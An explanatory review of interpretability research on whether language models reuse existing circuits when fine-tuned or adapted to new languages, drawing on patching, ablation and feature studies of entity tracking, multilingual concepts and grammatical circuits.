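# Reuse of existing circuits when language models are adapted to new languages and domains

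## What would count as reusing a circuit?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it is trained to make these predictions on a very large body of text. Developers often train the model further on a language it handles badly, on program code, or on medical, legal or financial documents. The adapted model can then do something new, but one cannot tell how from its outputs alone. Further training may have put existing mechanisms to new use, so that the parts that make an English verb agree with its subject now do the same in Finnish. Or it may have built a second set of parts alongside the first. This matters in practice because repairing or damaging a shared mechanism affects every language that relies on it.

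### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, for instance from a noun to a verb ten words later. It also contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately and is made up of units called neurons. Every head and every MLP takes its input from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. Because the outputs are added together, a head in an early layer can directly affect an MLP twenty layers later. Outer layers are the ones nearest the input and the output, and middle layers are the ones in between.

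Activations are the numbers that a model's components produce on a given input. A feature is a direction in those activations that represents one recognisable property or concept, such as "this text is in French". Models represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so a single head or neuron commonly takes part in several unrelated jobs. A circuit is a small set of components and their connections that together produce one behaviour. Researchers treat the components as nodes in a graph and the connections as edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges even in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

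Training adjusts a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each component computes. Continued pretraining uses the original next-token objective on new text, often billions of tokens. Fine-tuning in the narrower sense uses far less data, typically thousands of examples of the desired behaviour, such as answered questions or solved sums. Some fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction that is added to them.

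### Patching, ablation and learned dictionaries

Activation patching compares two runs of a model. A competent model favours "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and "is" after "The key on the cabinet". A researcher copies one component's activation from the "key" run into the "keys" run and measures how far the prediction moves from "are" towards "is". A large movement shows that the component carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Testing every edge (a connection between components) this way is slow, so many studies estimate the effects from gradients instead. Hanna and colleagues introduced one such method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which scores all edges together by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs.

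Researchers ablate a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, then measure what the model can no longer do. They can test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. This share is the circuit's faithfulness. One common formula for it is (m − b′)/(b − b′), where b is the full model's score on clean inputs, b′ is its score on corrupted inputs, and m is the circuit's score on its own. A value of 1 means that the circuit accounts for the behaviour, and 0 means that it does no better than the full model does on corrupted inputs. Layer reversion is a coarser, related method in which researchers restore chosen layers of an adapted model to their weights before adaptation.

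A sparse autoencoder is a second network, much smaller than the language model, that researchers use to separate superposed features. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Many of these directions match recognisable concepts, and researchers can amplify or remove them one at a time.

A crosscoder learns one such dictionary for two models together, with a separate decoder (the part that rebuilds the activations) for each. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) describes the usual way of sorting the entries, which is to divide the length of an entry's decoder vector in the base model by the sum of its lengths in both models. A ratio near 1 marks a feature of the base model only, near 0 a feature of the adapted model only, and near 0.5 a shared one. Standard crosscoders miss the rare, small changes that a narrow fine-tune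 makes, because their training rewards accurate rebuilding of activations and the few active entries go to frequent, shared features. Finding no new features with a standard crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Kassem and colleagues add a training term for the difference between the two models' activations, and recover directions that change the fine-tuned behaviour when manipulated.

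### Four things that adaptation can do

Suppose a model trained mostly on English receives continued pretraining on Finnish. The table lists four things that could happen to its circuit for subject–verb agreement and the evidence each should leave.

| Outcome | Patching | Ablation | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same circuit, strengthened | The old components carry nearly all of the effect in Finnish; copying their activations from the adapted model into the original improves the original | Disabling the old circuit ruins agreement in both languages; other components matter little | The changes that matter lie in the old circuit or in what feeds it |
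| Same circuit with additions | The old components carry most of the effect, and extra ones carry the rest | Disabling the old circuit ruins both languages; disabling the extras costs only the gain | Consequential changes also appear in components outside the old circuit |
| Parallel machinery | Patching the old circuit hardly affects Finnish; other components carry it | Disabling the old circuit hurts English alone, and disabling the new one hurts Finnish alone | Changes concentrate outside the old circuit, which stays much as it was |
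| Replacement | The old components carry neither language | Disabling the old components costs little; the new ones now serve whatever ability remains in both | Training has overwritten the old circuit's weights |

The first two rows count as reuse. In both, the adapted model performs the new task through components that did the corresponding work before adaptation, and showing this requires an intervention. Real models may well mix the rows, with shared components in the middle layers and separate ones for reading and writing each language, so reuse should be judged for each circuit rather than for the whole model.

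Weight changes are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. Full training changes almost every weight a little, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Methods that subtract one model from the other have a related problem. *TuCo* (2025) informally describes the original model's final state as the sum of what its circuits add to the residual stream, with fine-tuning adding further circuits to that sum. In this picture, subtracting the original layer's output from the fine-tuned layer's output on the same input isolates the contribution of fine-tuning. The calculation doesn't require knowing what the circuits are, but for the same reason it cannot separate the first row from the second or third, because an old head that now contributes more and a newly recruited head leave the same sort of difference.

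### Conditions that favour reuse

Five conditions plausibly make reuse more likely:

- The old and the new task are related, so that an existing circuit already computes most of what the new task needs.
- The model already has the ability in fair strength, and training reduces error faster by adjusting a working circuit than by assembling another.
- The model has spare capacity, so that new vocabulary and facts need not displace the old components.
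- The update is small, in data or in trainable weights, and the model ends up close to where it began.
- Some of the old data stays in the mix, and errors on it keep the old circuit in place.

The condition about capacity is the least secure of these, since one could argue that a cramped model is forced to share.

A small fine-tune on a familiar task meets most of these conditions, so few people would be surprised to find reuse there. Continued pretraining on a new language may meet almost none of them. The data runs to billions of tokens, the model may start with little ability in the language, a new vocabulary takes up room in the model, and developers may leave out the old data. Reuse that persists in this setting would be a much more general property of these models. If it doesn't persist, varying the conditions one at a time can show which of them it depended on.

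In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose mathematical tasks that the base models did badly, such as finding least common multiples or continuing number sequences. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on a few thousand examples per task and extracted a circuit at each checkpoint, keeping the top 5% of edges. The nodes stayed largely the same, while the edges changed at two to three times the rate of the nodes. The added and deleted edges clustered in the middle layers, and the earliest layers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which circuits only gained components. Part of the gap between nodes and edges probably comes from how they are counted, because a node stays in a circuit as long as any one of its edges does. Still, the result suggests that even a small update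 can change many of a circuit's edges when the existing ability is weak.

### Shared heads and shared work

Many comparisons of circuits begin by counting shared components. For example, suppose we rank the attention heads of a model with 1,024 heads, the number in Llama-7B (32 layers of 32 heads), by their patching effect on agreement in English, do the same for Finnish, and keep the top 20 for each language. If the two lists were independent random draws, they would share about 0.4 heads on average (20 × 20/1,024). If they actually share 12, they contain 28 different heads in total, so their Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists, is 12/28, or 0.43. Under the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, the probability that the lists would share 12 or more heads if chosen at random is below one in 10¹⁷.

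So the overlap is no accident, but it doesn't show what the 12 heads do. A head that does several jobs may do one in English and another in Finnish. The model may use the shared heads for every sentence, whatever the task, and the eight heads unique to each language may include those that determine the verb's form.

Hanna and colleagues tested whether circuits that overlap can perform each other's tasks. For each of nine simple tasks on GPT-2 small, they found the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness, then ran every circuit on every other task. Cross-task faithfulness generally rose with overlap, with a correlation of 0.86 for nodes, but moderate overlap was a poor predictor. One task asks for the country of a given capital, and another asks for the category to which a word belongs (a diamond is a gem). Their circuits have a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a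 faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Two versions of a number-comparison task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each circuit worked well on the other's task. Comparisons between languages, including the mapping of agreement circuits across 29 of them, are therefore ambiguous wherever overlap is moderate. Running the English circuit on Finnish sentences with everything else disabled, and then the reverse, would resolve the ambiguity for that pair.

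Faithfulness can also mislead when the prompts used to find a circuit mix tasks that rely on different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding (recalling which object is in which box), and the binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks use different mechanisms. Yet a circuit extracted from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding, because it contained both mechanisms while appearing to be one. Similarly, a circuit extracted from bilingual prompts could be faithful to both languages because it contains a separate mechanism for each.

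Rai and colleagues also split single tasks into variants by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested 136 pairs of variants. The circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first entity in a prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth entity. A failure to transfer between English and Finnish would therefore reveal little about the difference between the languages if English circuits transfer just as badly between two kinds of English sentence.

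### The entity-tracking study

The best-known case for reuse predates most of these cautions. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it on a task with seven boxes. The prompt states which object is in which box, then asks what one of the boxes contains. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.14. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations, Goat-7B on synthetic arithmetic using LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic with all weights updated. Both arithmetic models were markedly better than Llama-7B at the box task, although neither had been fine-tuned on it.

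Prakash and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows particular connections, to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. The heads fall into four groups. Five gather information from the segment around an earlier mention of the box, twenty detect the position of the correct object in the list, seven pass that position to the end of the prompt, and forty use it to fetch the object. They then ran exactly the same 72 heads in the other models and replaced every other head's output with its average.

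| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. Vicuna therefore keeps roughly the same circuit as Llama-7B, though its accuracy rose so little that fine-tuning had little to add. Goat and FLoat also keep the circuit but need more components to reach their full accuracy, so they belong in the second row of the outcomes table.

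New searches in Goat and FLoat each found a circuit of 175 heads. In both, 54 of the original 72 heads recur in the same group, compared with about 4 expected from random draws. The Jaccard index is only 54/193, or 0.28, because it falls whenever one circuit grows, even if the larger circuit still contains the old one. It is therefore a poor measure of the second outcome. The growth should also be interpreted with caution, because the search started from 90 candidate heads in Llama-7B but 200 in each arithmetic model, and patching scores have no natural cut-off.

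The study tested what the heads do as well as counting them. The researchers built pairs of prompts that separate the effects of the object, the box label and the object's position, and patched each group of heads between them. The three groups whose role they could identify had the same role in all four models. They also patched across models, copying activations from Goat or FLoat into the same heads of Llama-7B on the same prompt. Replacing the output of the fetching heads was enough to raise Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned model. We would expect this if fine-tuning strengthened the existing circuit, and it would be hard to explain if the two models encoded objects in unrelated ways.

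A result in the appendices makes it less clear that fine-tuning added new components to the circuit. When run in the unadapted Llama-7B, Goat's 175-head circuit scored 0.77, while Llama-7B's own smaller circuit and the whole model both scored 0.66. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some heads in the full model make the right answer less likely, which would explain how a circuit can outperform the whole model. But the larger circuit's advantage over the smaller one suggests that many of its extra heads were already useful before any arithmetic training. Fine-tuning may have increased their influence instead of creating their function.

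The evidence covers only one task and three fine-tunes, as the researchers point out. It is also limited to attention heads. Every MLP stayed active throughout, so the experiments would have missed any new mechanisms there. The ablation results were less clear than the patching results. With the fetching heads disabled, the isolated circuit's score dropped to zero, but the full Llama-7B still scored 0.19, perhaps because backup heads become active when the main ones fail. The setting also favored reuse, since the model was already moderately good at the task and the training data never required a new way of tracking boxes.

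### How far extracted circuits belong to their tasks

The entity-tracking study used random circuits as its baseline, which is easy to beat. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied a stricter test to six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They checked whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same units recur across examples of a task, and whether it is specific, meaning that disabling it hurts its own task more than disabling another task's circuit does. For each example they kept the top 10% of units, and they defined a task's circuit as the units kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with heads and whole MLP blocks as units, and once with single MLP neurons.

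Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples of a task but hardly specific to that task. With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit, but disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks. With a second extraction method, relevance patching, this gap was 5.4 points. Neuron circuits were more specific but less consistent. Under EAP-IG, their gap was 29.4 points, and the task circuit covered just 3.9% of a typical example's circuit. Results were similar when activations were replaced with their average over inputs instead of zero. In the one model where Li and Subramani tried features from a sparse autoencoder, feature circuits gave results similar to neuron circuits.

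Measured by the Jaccard index over attention heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The circuits that two different methods extracted for the same task in the same model overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. These shared components look more like general infrastructure than a mechanism for any particular task.

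The worked example's overlap of 0.43 is far above chance but below what addition and science questions can reach by sharing infrastructure. The comparison is rough because the example counts only heads and keeps the top 2%, while MLP blocks account for much of the sharing that Li and Subramani found. Low overlap is also hard to interpret when the units are neurons. If two examples of the same task share few neurons, two languages that share few neurons may still use the same machinery.

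Figures for models before and after fine-tuning vary just as widely. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) compared the 300 top-ranked edges behind biased completions about in-groups and out-groups. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare preserved 92% of the in-group edges in GPT-2 Small and 2% in Llama-2. A debiasing fine-tune preserved none of the in-group edges in Llama-3 but 84% of those in the combined circuit, which may reflect unstable rankings more than replaced mechanisms. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studies how a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate up or down, allows a better comparison because it also measures overlap within a single model. Base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared 0.64 to 0.66 of their top edges, while the overlap between low and high anchors within a single model was 0.66 to 0.71. Instruction tuning therefore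 changed the ranking only slightly more than a change of prompt did.

The entity-tracking result is stronger evidence of reuse than overlap alone, because it rests on running one model's circuit in another and on patching to test what the components do. However, its control uses random heads rather than an equal-sized circuit for an unrelated task. The unrelated-task control could also be used for languages. The overlap between English and Finnish agreement circuits is informative if it clearly exceeds the overlap between the circuits for agreement and, say, addition within English, provided that the extraction method and unit of counting are the same throughout.

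## Do multilingual models share concepts across languages?

An attention head can do the same job in English and Finnish only if its inputs represent features such as a plural subject similarly in both languages. Shared circuits therefore depend on language-agnostic representations, which stay much the same when the same meaning is expressed in different languages. Several research groups have looked for these representations in models trained on many languages together, and describe three stages in which early layers process the input language, middle layers operate on meaning shared across languages, and late layers produce the output language.

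### The evidence for three stages

The account relies heavily on the logit lens, a way of reading a model's prediction before the last layer. After the last layer, a transformer multiplies the residual stream at the current position by an unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the resulting scores into next-token probabilities. Because the residual stream is a vector of the same length at every layer, a researcher can take the vector h⁽ʲ⁾ from a middle layer j and calculate softmax(U h⁽ʲ⁾), skipping the remaining layers.

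Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and asked for the translation of a fifth, such as "fleur". The researchers chose answers that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could measure each version's probability at every layer. Neither version had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end. All three model sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, showed this pattern. Wendler and colleagues call these three phases input space, concept space and output space.

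The lens reveals little about the first stage. In early layers it spreads probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, which shows only that early activations don't resemble those U normally receives. Learned features provide better evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They recorded which features were active on the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. For each layer, they calculated the Jaccard index of the features active in each pair of translations and compared it with the index for unrelated paragraphs. Features near the input and output were highly language-specific, while those in the middle were much less so.

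Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, tested the later stages with factual questions, such as the capital of Canada, in LLaMA2-7B and in BLOOM-560M, a smaller model with more balanced training data. They compared activations at the last token of the same question in two languages. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, peaked at about 0.8 in the middle layers. Some similarity was inevitable because every prompt ended with "The answer is:" or its translation, so pairs of different facts are a useful baseline. In LLaMA2, which has 32 layers, similarity between unrelated facts fell at around layer 9. Similarity between two facts of the same kind, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, fell from layer 12, while similarity for the same fact in two languages stayed high until layer 28. The middle layers therefore seem to represent first the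 kind of question and then the particular answer in a form that the languages share.

Models can also fail when converting an answer into the output language. When LLaMA2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. Bypassing the final layers with a linear shortcut improved both accuracy and consistency across languages. Because this result comes from an intervention, it is better evidence than any lens reading that these errors arise in the late layers.

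Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found that the middle layers in the three-stage account still retain information about the input's language. They averaged the activations of Llama 3.2 1B over each sentence and trained a classifier to identify the language from the average. Across about 200 languages, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Translations of the same sentence into Portuguese, Spanish and French also clustered by language instead of content. Even in the middle layer, 98 or 99% of sentences lay nearest to the centre of their own language's cluster.

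Martins and Dunn accept that language-agnostic concepts may exist alongside this information. Both could be present if each activation were a sum, h = c + v, where c depends only on the meaning and v only on the language. A large enough v would group all the French sentences together and make the language easy to identify, even if c were identical in every language. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) tested a decomposition of this kind in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* by mixing the activations for one fact in two languages in varying proportions. The answer generally remained correct while its language changed. According to *LangFIR* (2026), a study of language-specific features, Dumas and colleagues (2025) also separated language from concept, using activation patching. Even if concepts are shared, the language has to persist through the middle layers in some form, because the late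 layers need it to choose the right words.

### Tracing "the opposite of small"

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder except that its features stand in for the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. For each prompt, the researchers built an attribution graph showing how features influenced one another and the answer, then pruned the parts that had little effect.

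The three graphs were very similar. Features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language, partly from the opening quotation mark, and made the model answer in that language.

The researchers then changed each part separately. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model produce a synonym of "small" in the right language. Replacing the smallness features with heat features, also from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Swapping the language features in the first few layers changed the language of the answer and left the rest of the computation intact. The synonym swap required unnaturally strong activations. The researchers used six times the strength in the original synonym prompt, though the swap began to work at about four times in all three languages. The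 English features therefore seem to fit the French and Chinese computations about as well as the English one.

This is one very simple task, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they cannot trace the crucial interaction between the antonym and largeness features, which seems to work by changing where the heads attend.

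Larger models appear to share more features across languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and they may differ in more than size. Still, the result counts against the idea that models share features across languages mainly because they have limited capacity.

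### Grammatical features in Llama-3 and Aya

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared grammar rather than shared word meanings. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to predict the concept from the activations at layer 16. They used gradients to estimate which sparse-autoencoder features influenced each probe most, and kept the top 32.

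For some concepts, languages shared up to half of these features, and the two models gave similar results despite their different training data. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The multilingual features of different concepts overlapped much less, by 13.9% on average. The two percentages come from slightly different counts, but the gap suggests that the languages share representations of particular concepts, not just general grammar features.

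The ablation results support the same conclusion. Brinkmann and colleagues counted a feature as multilingual if it was among the top features in at least two languages. Ablating all the multilingual features in Llama-3 reduced the probes' average performance to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%. A small number of features shared by many languages therefore account for most of the effect.

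However, the probes are separate classifiers, so disabling the features a probe relies on may not disable the model's own grammar. The researchers therefore also intervened while Llama-3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Forcing a single shared feature to a high or low value often changed a verb's tense or a pronoun's gender, usually without disturbing other grammatical properties. For some concepts, one feature was not enough, and the forced values often lay far outside the natural range. Some features that strongly affected a probe had less effect on the model's output.

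Brinkmann and colleagues may have overestimated how much the languages share, because they trained their autoencoders on mostly English text. They checked that the autoencoders rebuilt activations adequately in other languages, but the autoencoders could still have missed a feature that only Turkish uses. They also studied only one middle layer, so their results support the second stage of the account but don't test the other two.

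### Is the shared space English?

Schut and colleagues come close to a stronger reading of the lens results, that models translate their input into English, work in English and translate the result back. They had four models generate sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but articles and prepositions rarely did in Llama and Aya. The counts for the European languages include words spelled the same as in English, for which the lens cannot tell the two languages apart.

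Schut and colleagues also steered the models by adding vectors for a topic, such as animals, to their activations. Vectors made from English examples worked better than vectors made from examples in the output language. They argue that vectors from every language should work about equally well in a neutral space. But vectors for the same topic were fairly similar across languages, so English examples may give a cleaner estimate of a shared direction because the models were trained mostly on English.

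Wendler and colleagues argue, more moderately, that the middle layers work with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Training data seems to affect how close they are to English. When Wang, Adel and colleagues identified the language of the top tokens in the middle and upper layers, English dominated in LLaMA2, but BLOOM had a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, English behaves more like a default output. The features for largeness often promote the English word directly, while the French and Chinese words depend more on additional language-specific features.

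Much of this evidence comes from applying the unembedding matrix to layers it was not trained to decode. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, argue that the apparent latent language depends partly on the probe. They compared three ways of assigning a language to the same activations, using up to 12 models and 27 languages.

| Probe | What it measures | Likely bias |
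|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Which tokens the unembedding matrix would make probable | Towards English, whose tokens remain easy to decode |
| Tuned lens | The same, after a trained correction that predicts the final layer's state | Towards the output language, because the final state is the training target |
| Gaussian mixture model | Which language's cluster of activations the state most resembles | Towards the input language, because researchers fit the clusters to text in each language |

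The probes disagreed systematically. Between half and three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.1's layers, for example, the logit lens gave a large share of probability to English, while the mixture model already favoured the language of the prompt. Bayazit and colleagues also followed OLMo-2 and Apertus through pretraining and found that agreement between the mixture model and decoding through the output vocabulary remained low.

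Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison cannot establish which probe is right, because nobody can observe a latent language directly. But it does undermine any claim that a model translates into English internally if that claim rests only on a lens reading. The criticism applies less to the feature swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the researchers measured how the swaps changed the model's answers. The same is true of the advantage of English steering vectors, so English probably has some privileged role whichever probe one prefers.

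### Models trained without English

Changing the training data is a more direct way to find out what English contributes. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the English share from 20% to 90%. They trained another model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. The transcoders were trained on equal amounts of each language, which should reduce the bias towards English that mostly English training data could introduce.

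They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. The score is H / log 5, where H = −Σ p_l log p_l is the entropy and p_l is the share of the text sequences activating the feature that are in language l. A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. A feature equally active in two languages and inactive in the rest scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43.

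In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English followed the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B also showed the pattern, but a set of 4-layer models trained on simple stories did not. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size to show it. That fits the greater sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the 4-layer and 12-layer models differ in depth and training text as well as size.

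So a shared space needs neither English nor any other dominant language. But as English's share of the training data grew, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84%. This supports the moderate position of Wendler and colleagues, in which languages share concepts but the dominant training language biases those concepts towards itself. Harrasse and colleagues make the stronger claim that the shared space is "a fundamental architectural property", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one small model trained without English.

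They also intervened on the last stage. Switching off one language's late-layer features and adding another's made words in the second language much more likely, though a perfect answer usually took further adjustments. When they fine-tuned the models on single languages, the largest feature changes were also in late layers. The interventions show that late features help control the output language, but they don't show which neurons or heads select it.

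### Shared features and separate components

Two languages can share representations and still process them through different components, and a feature in the residual stream does not indicate which component wrote it. For example, plural subjects often end in -s in written English and typically end in -t in written Finnish. Separate early components could detect these endings and add the same plural feature to the residual stream, and separate late components could use that feature to choose the verb form. The plural feature would then appear fully shared in a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle of the model, and removing it would break subject-verb agreement in both languages. Disabling one of the Finnish components, however, would impair agreement only in Finnish.

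The "opposite of small" study shows a hint of such a difference. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. A feature can evidently be active in every language but strongly influence the answer in only some. Part of the gap may come from the pruning threshold, since a feature just above it in English could fall just below it in Chinese.

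These models also learned their languages mostly at the same time, so shared features could form from the start. Even complete sharing in these models wouldn't show that a language added later, by continued pretraining, reuses existing circuits. Even for languages learned together, shared circuits have to be tested for separately from shared features. *The Same but Different* compares English and Chinese to test both whether models use the same circuits where the languages have the same grammatical process and whether they use different circuits where the processes differ.

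## Do languages share the circuits that do grammar and other tasks?

One of the first language-model circuits that researchers traced nearly in full completes sentences such as "After Mary and John sat down in the café, John passed the menu to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification. It is useful for comparing languages because it takes almost the same form in English and Chinese and doesn't depend on verb endings.

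Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small solves the task in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads look back to the first "John" and record that this name has occurred before.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up that record and steer the next group of heads away from both occurrences of "John".
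3. Name-mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some detect the duplicated name in a different way, some make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers take over only when researchers disable the regular ones. Researchers can test whether a head has its assigned role. A name mover, for example, should copy whatever name it attends to. GPT-2's three name movers put the input name among their top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

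### One circuit for English and Chinese

*The Same but Different* applies these tests to BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model that prefers the right name in 100% of English prompts and 95% of Chinese ones. The researchers counted how often each head contributed substantially to the residual stream over 50 prompts in each language. The English and Chinese counts had a correlation of 0.72, while the English indirect-object counts had a correlation of 0.48 with those for an unrelated English task, forming the past tense. The model therefore used more similar heads for the same task in two unrelated languages than for two tasks in English.

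The entity-tracking study had no such control, and 0.48 is high enough to make one necessary. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports that every MLP appeared in every task circuit it covers. Li and Subramani cite an earlier finding that GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect objects shares 78% of its heads with a task about coloured objects, and point out that a model may need such heads for every task.

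A single control task is a weak baseline, and the counting method tends to pick up generic components. Path patching and the role tests give stronger evidence. They showed that largely the same heads in BLOOM detected the repeated name, suppressed it and copied the other name in both languages.

Languages also share circuits for tasks other than grammar, though how much they share depends on the model. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines retrieval heads, which extract facts from long texts, in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57.6% of these heads were used for all five languages and 13.3% for only one. In a small Phi-3.5 model, the figures were 41.5% and 25.9%.

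### A past tense that only English marks

In the past tense, English changes "walk" to "walked", while Chinese leaves the verb as it is. The study that included the BLOOM comparison used this difference to look for language-specific parts in Qwen2-0.5B, which handles Chinese verbs better than BLOOM does. The prompts followed the pattern "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", with 62 verbs and their Chinese translations.

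In both languages, the model relies on three heads in layer 21 that promote the verb already used in the prompt, along with its variants and related words. Disabling these heads pushed the right verb down the model's ranking of possible next tokens by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese. Two heads in layer 19 promote past-tense forms in general. The researchers compared the activity of one of them across the two languages and found that it was often active in English but not in Chinese. Disabling both layer 19 heads hardly moved the correct English verb, but present-tense forms rose by 83 places on average.

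The two languages differed most clearly in the MLPs of the last four layers. Without them, the model preferred the past form to the present form in only 47% of English prompts, down from 97% and no better than guessing. The share of English prompts where the correct verb ranked first fell from 58% to 18%. In Chinese, that share went from 25% to 24%, a change of about one verb. The Chinese figures are weaker evidence because the model mostly fails the task in Chinese. Still, the pattern resembles the second of the four outcomes in the table, the same circuit with additions, although Qwen did not learn one of these languages after the other.

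### Similar circuits in unrelated models

*The Same but Different* also compares two separately trained models with the same architecture: GPT-2 small, which is English-only, and a distilled version of CPM, which is Chinese-only. In path patching experiments, both models had duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads, connected in much the same way. One difference is that GPT-2 has heads that make the names they attend to less likely to be predicted, while CPM has a head that suppresses the repeated name using information directly from the duplicate-token heads.

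Neither model could have reused the other's circuit, so they must have converged on the same solution, presumably because the task and the architecture leave few good alternatives. An English model that later learns Chinese could likewise build a second circuit with the same design. A researcher who compared only the steps of the two circuits would mistake the second circuit for reuse of the first.

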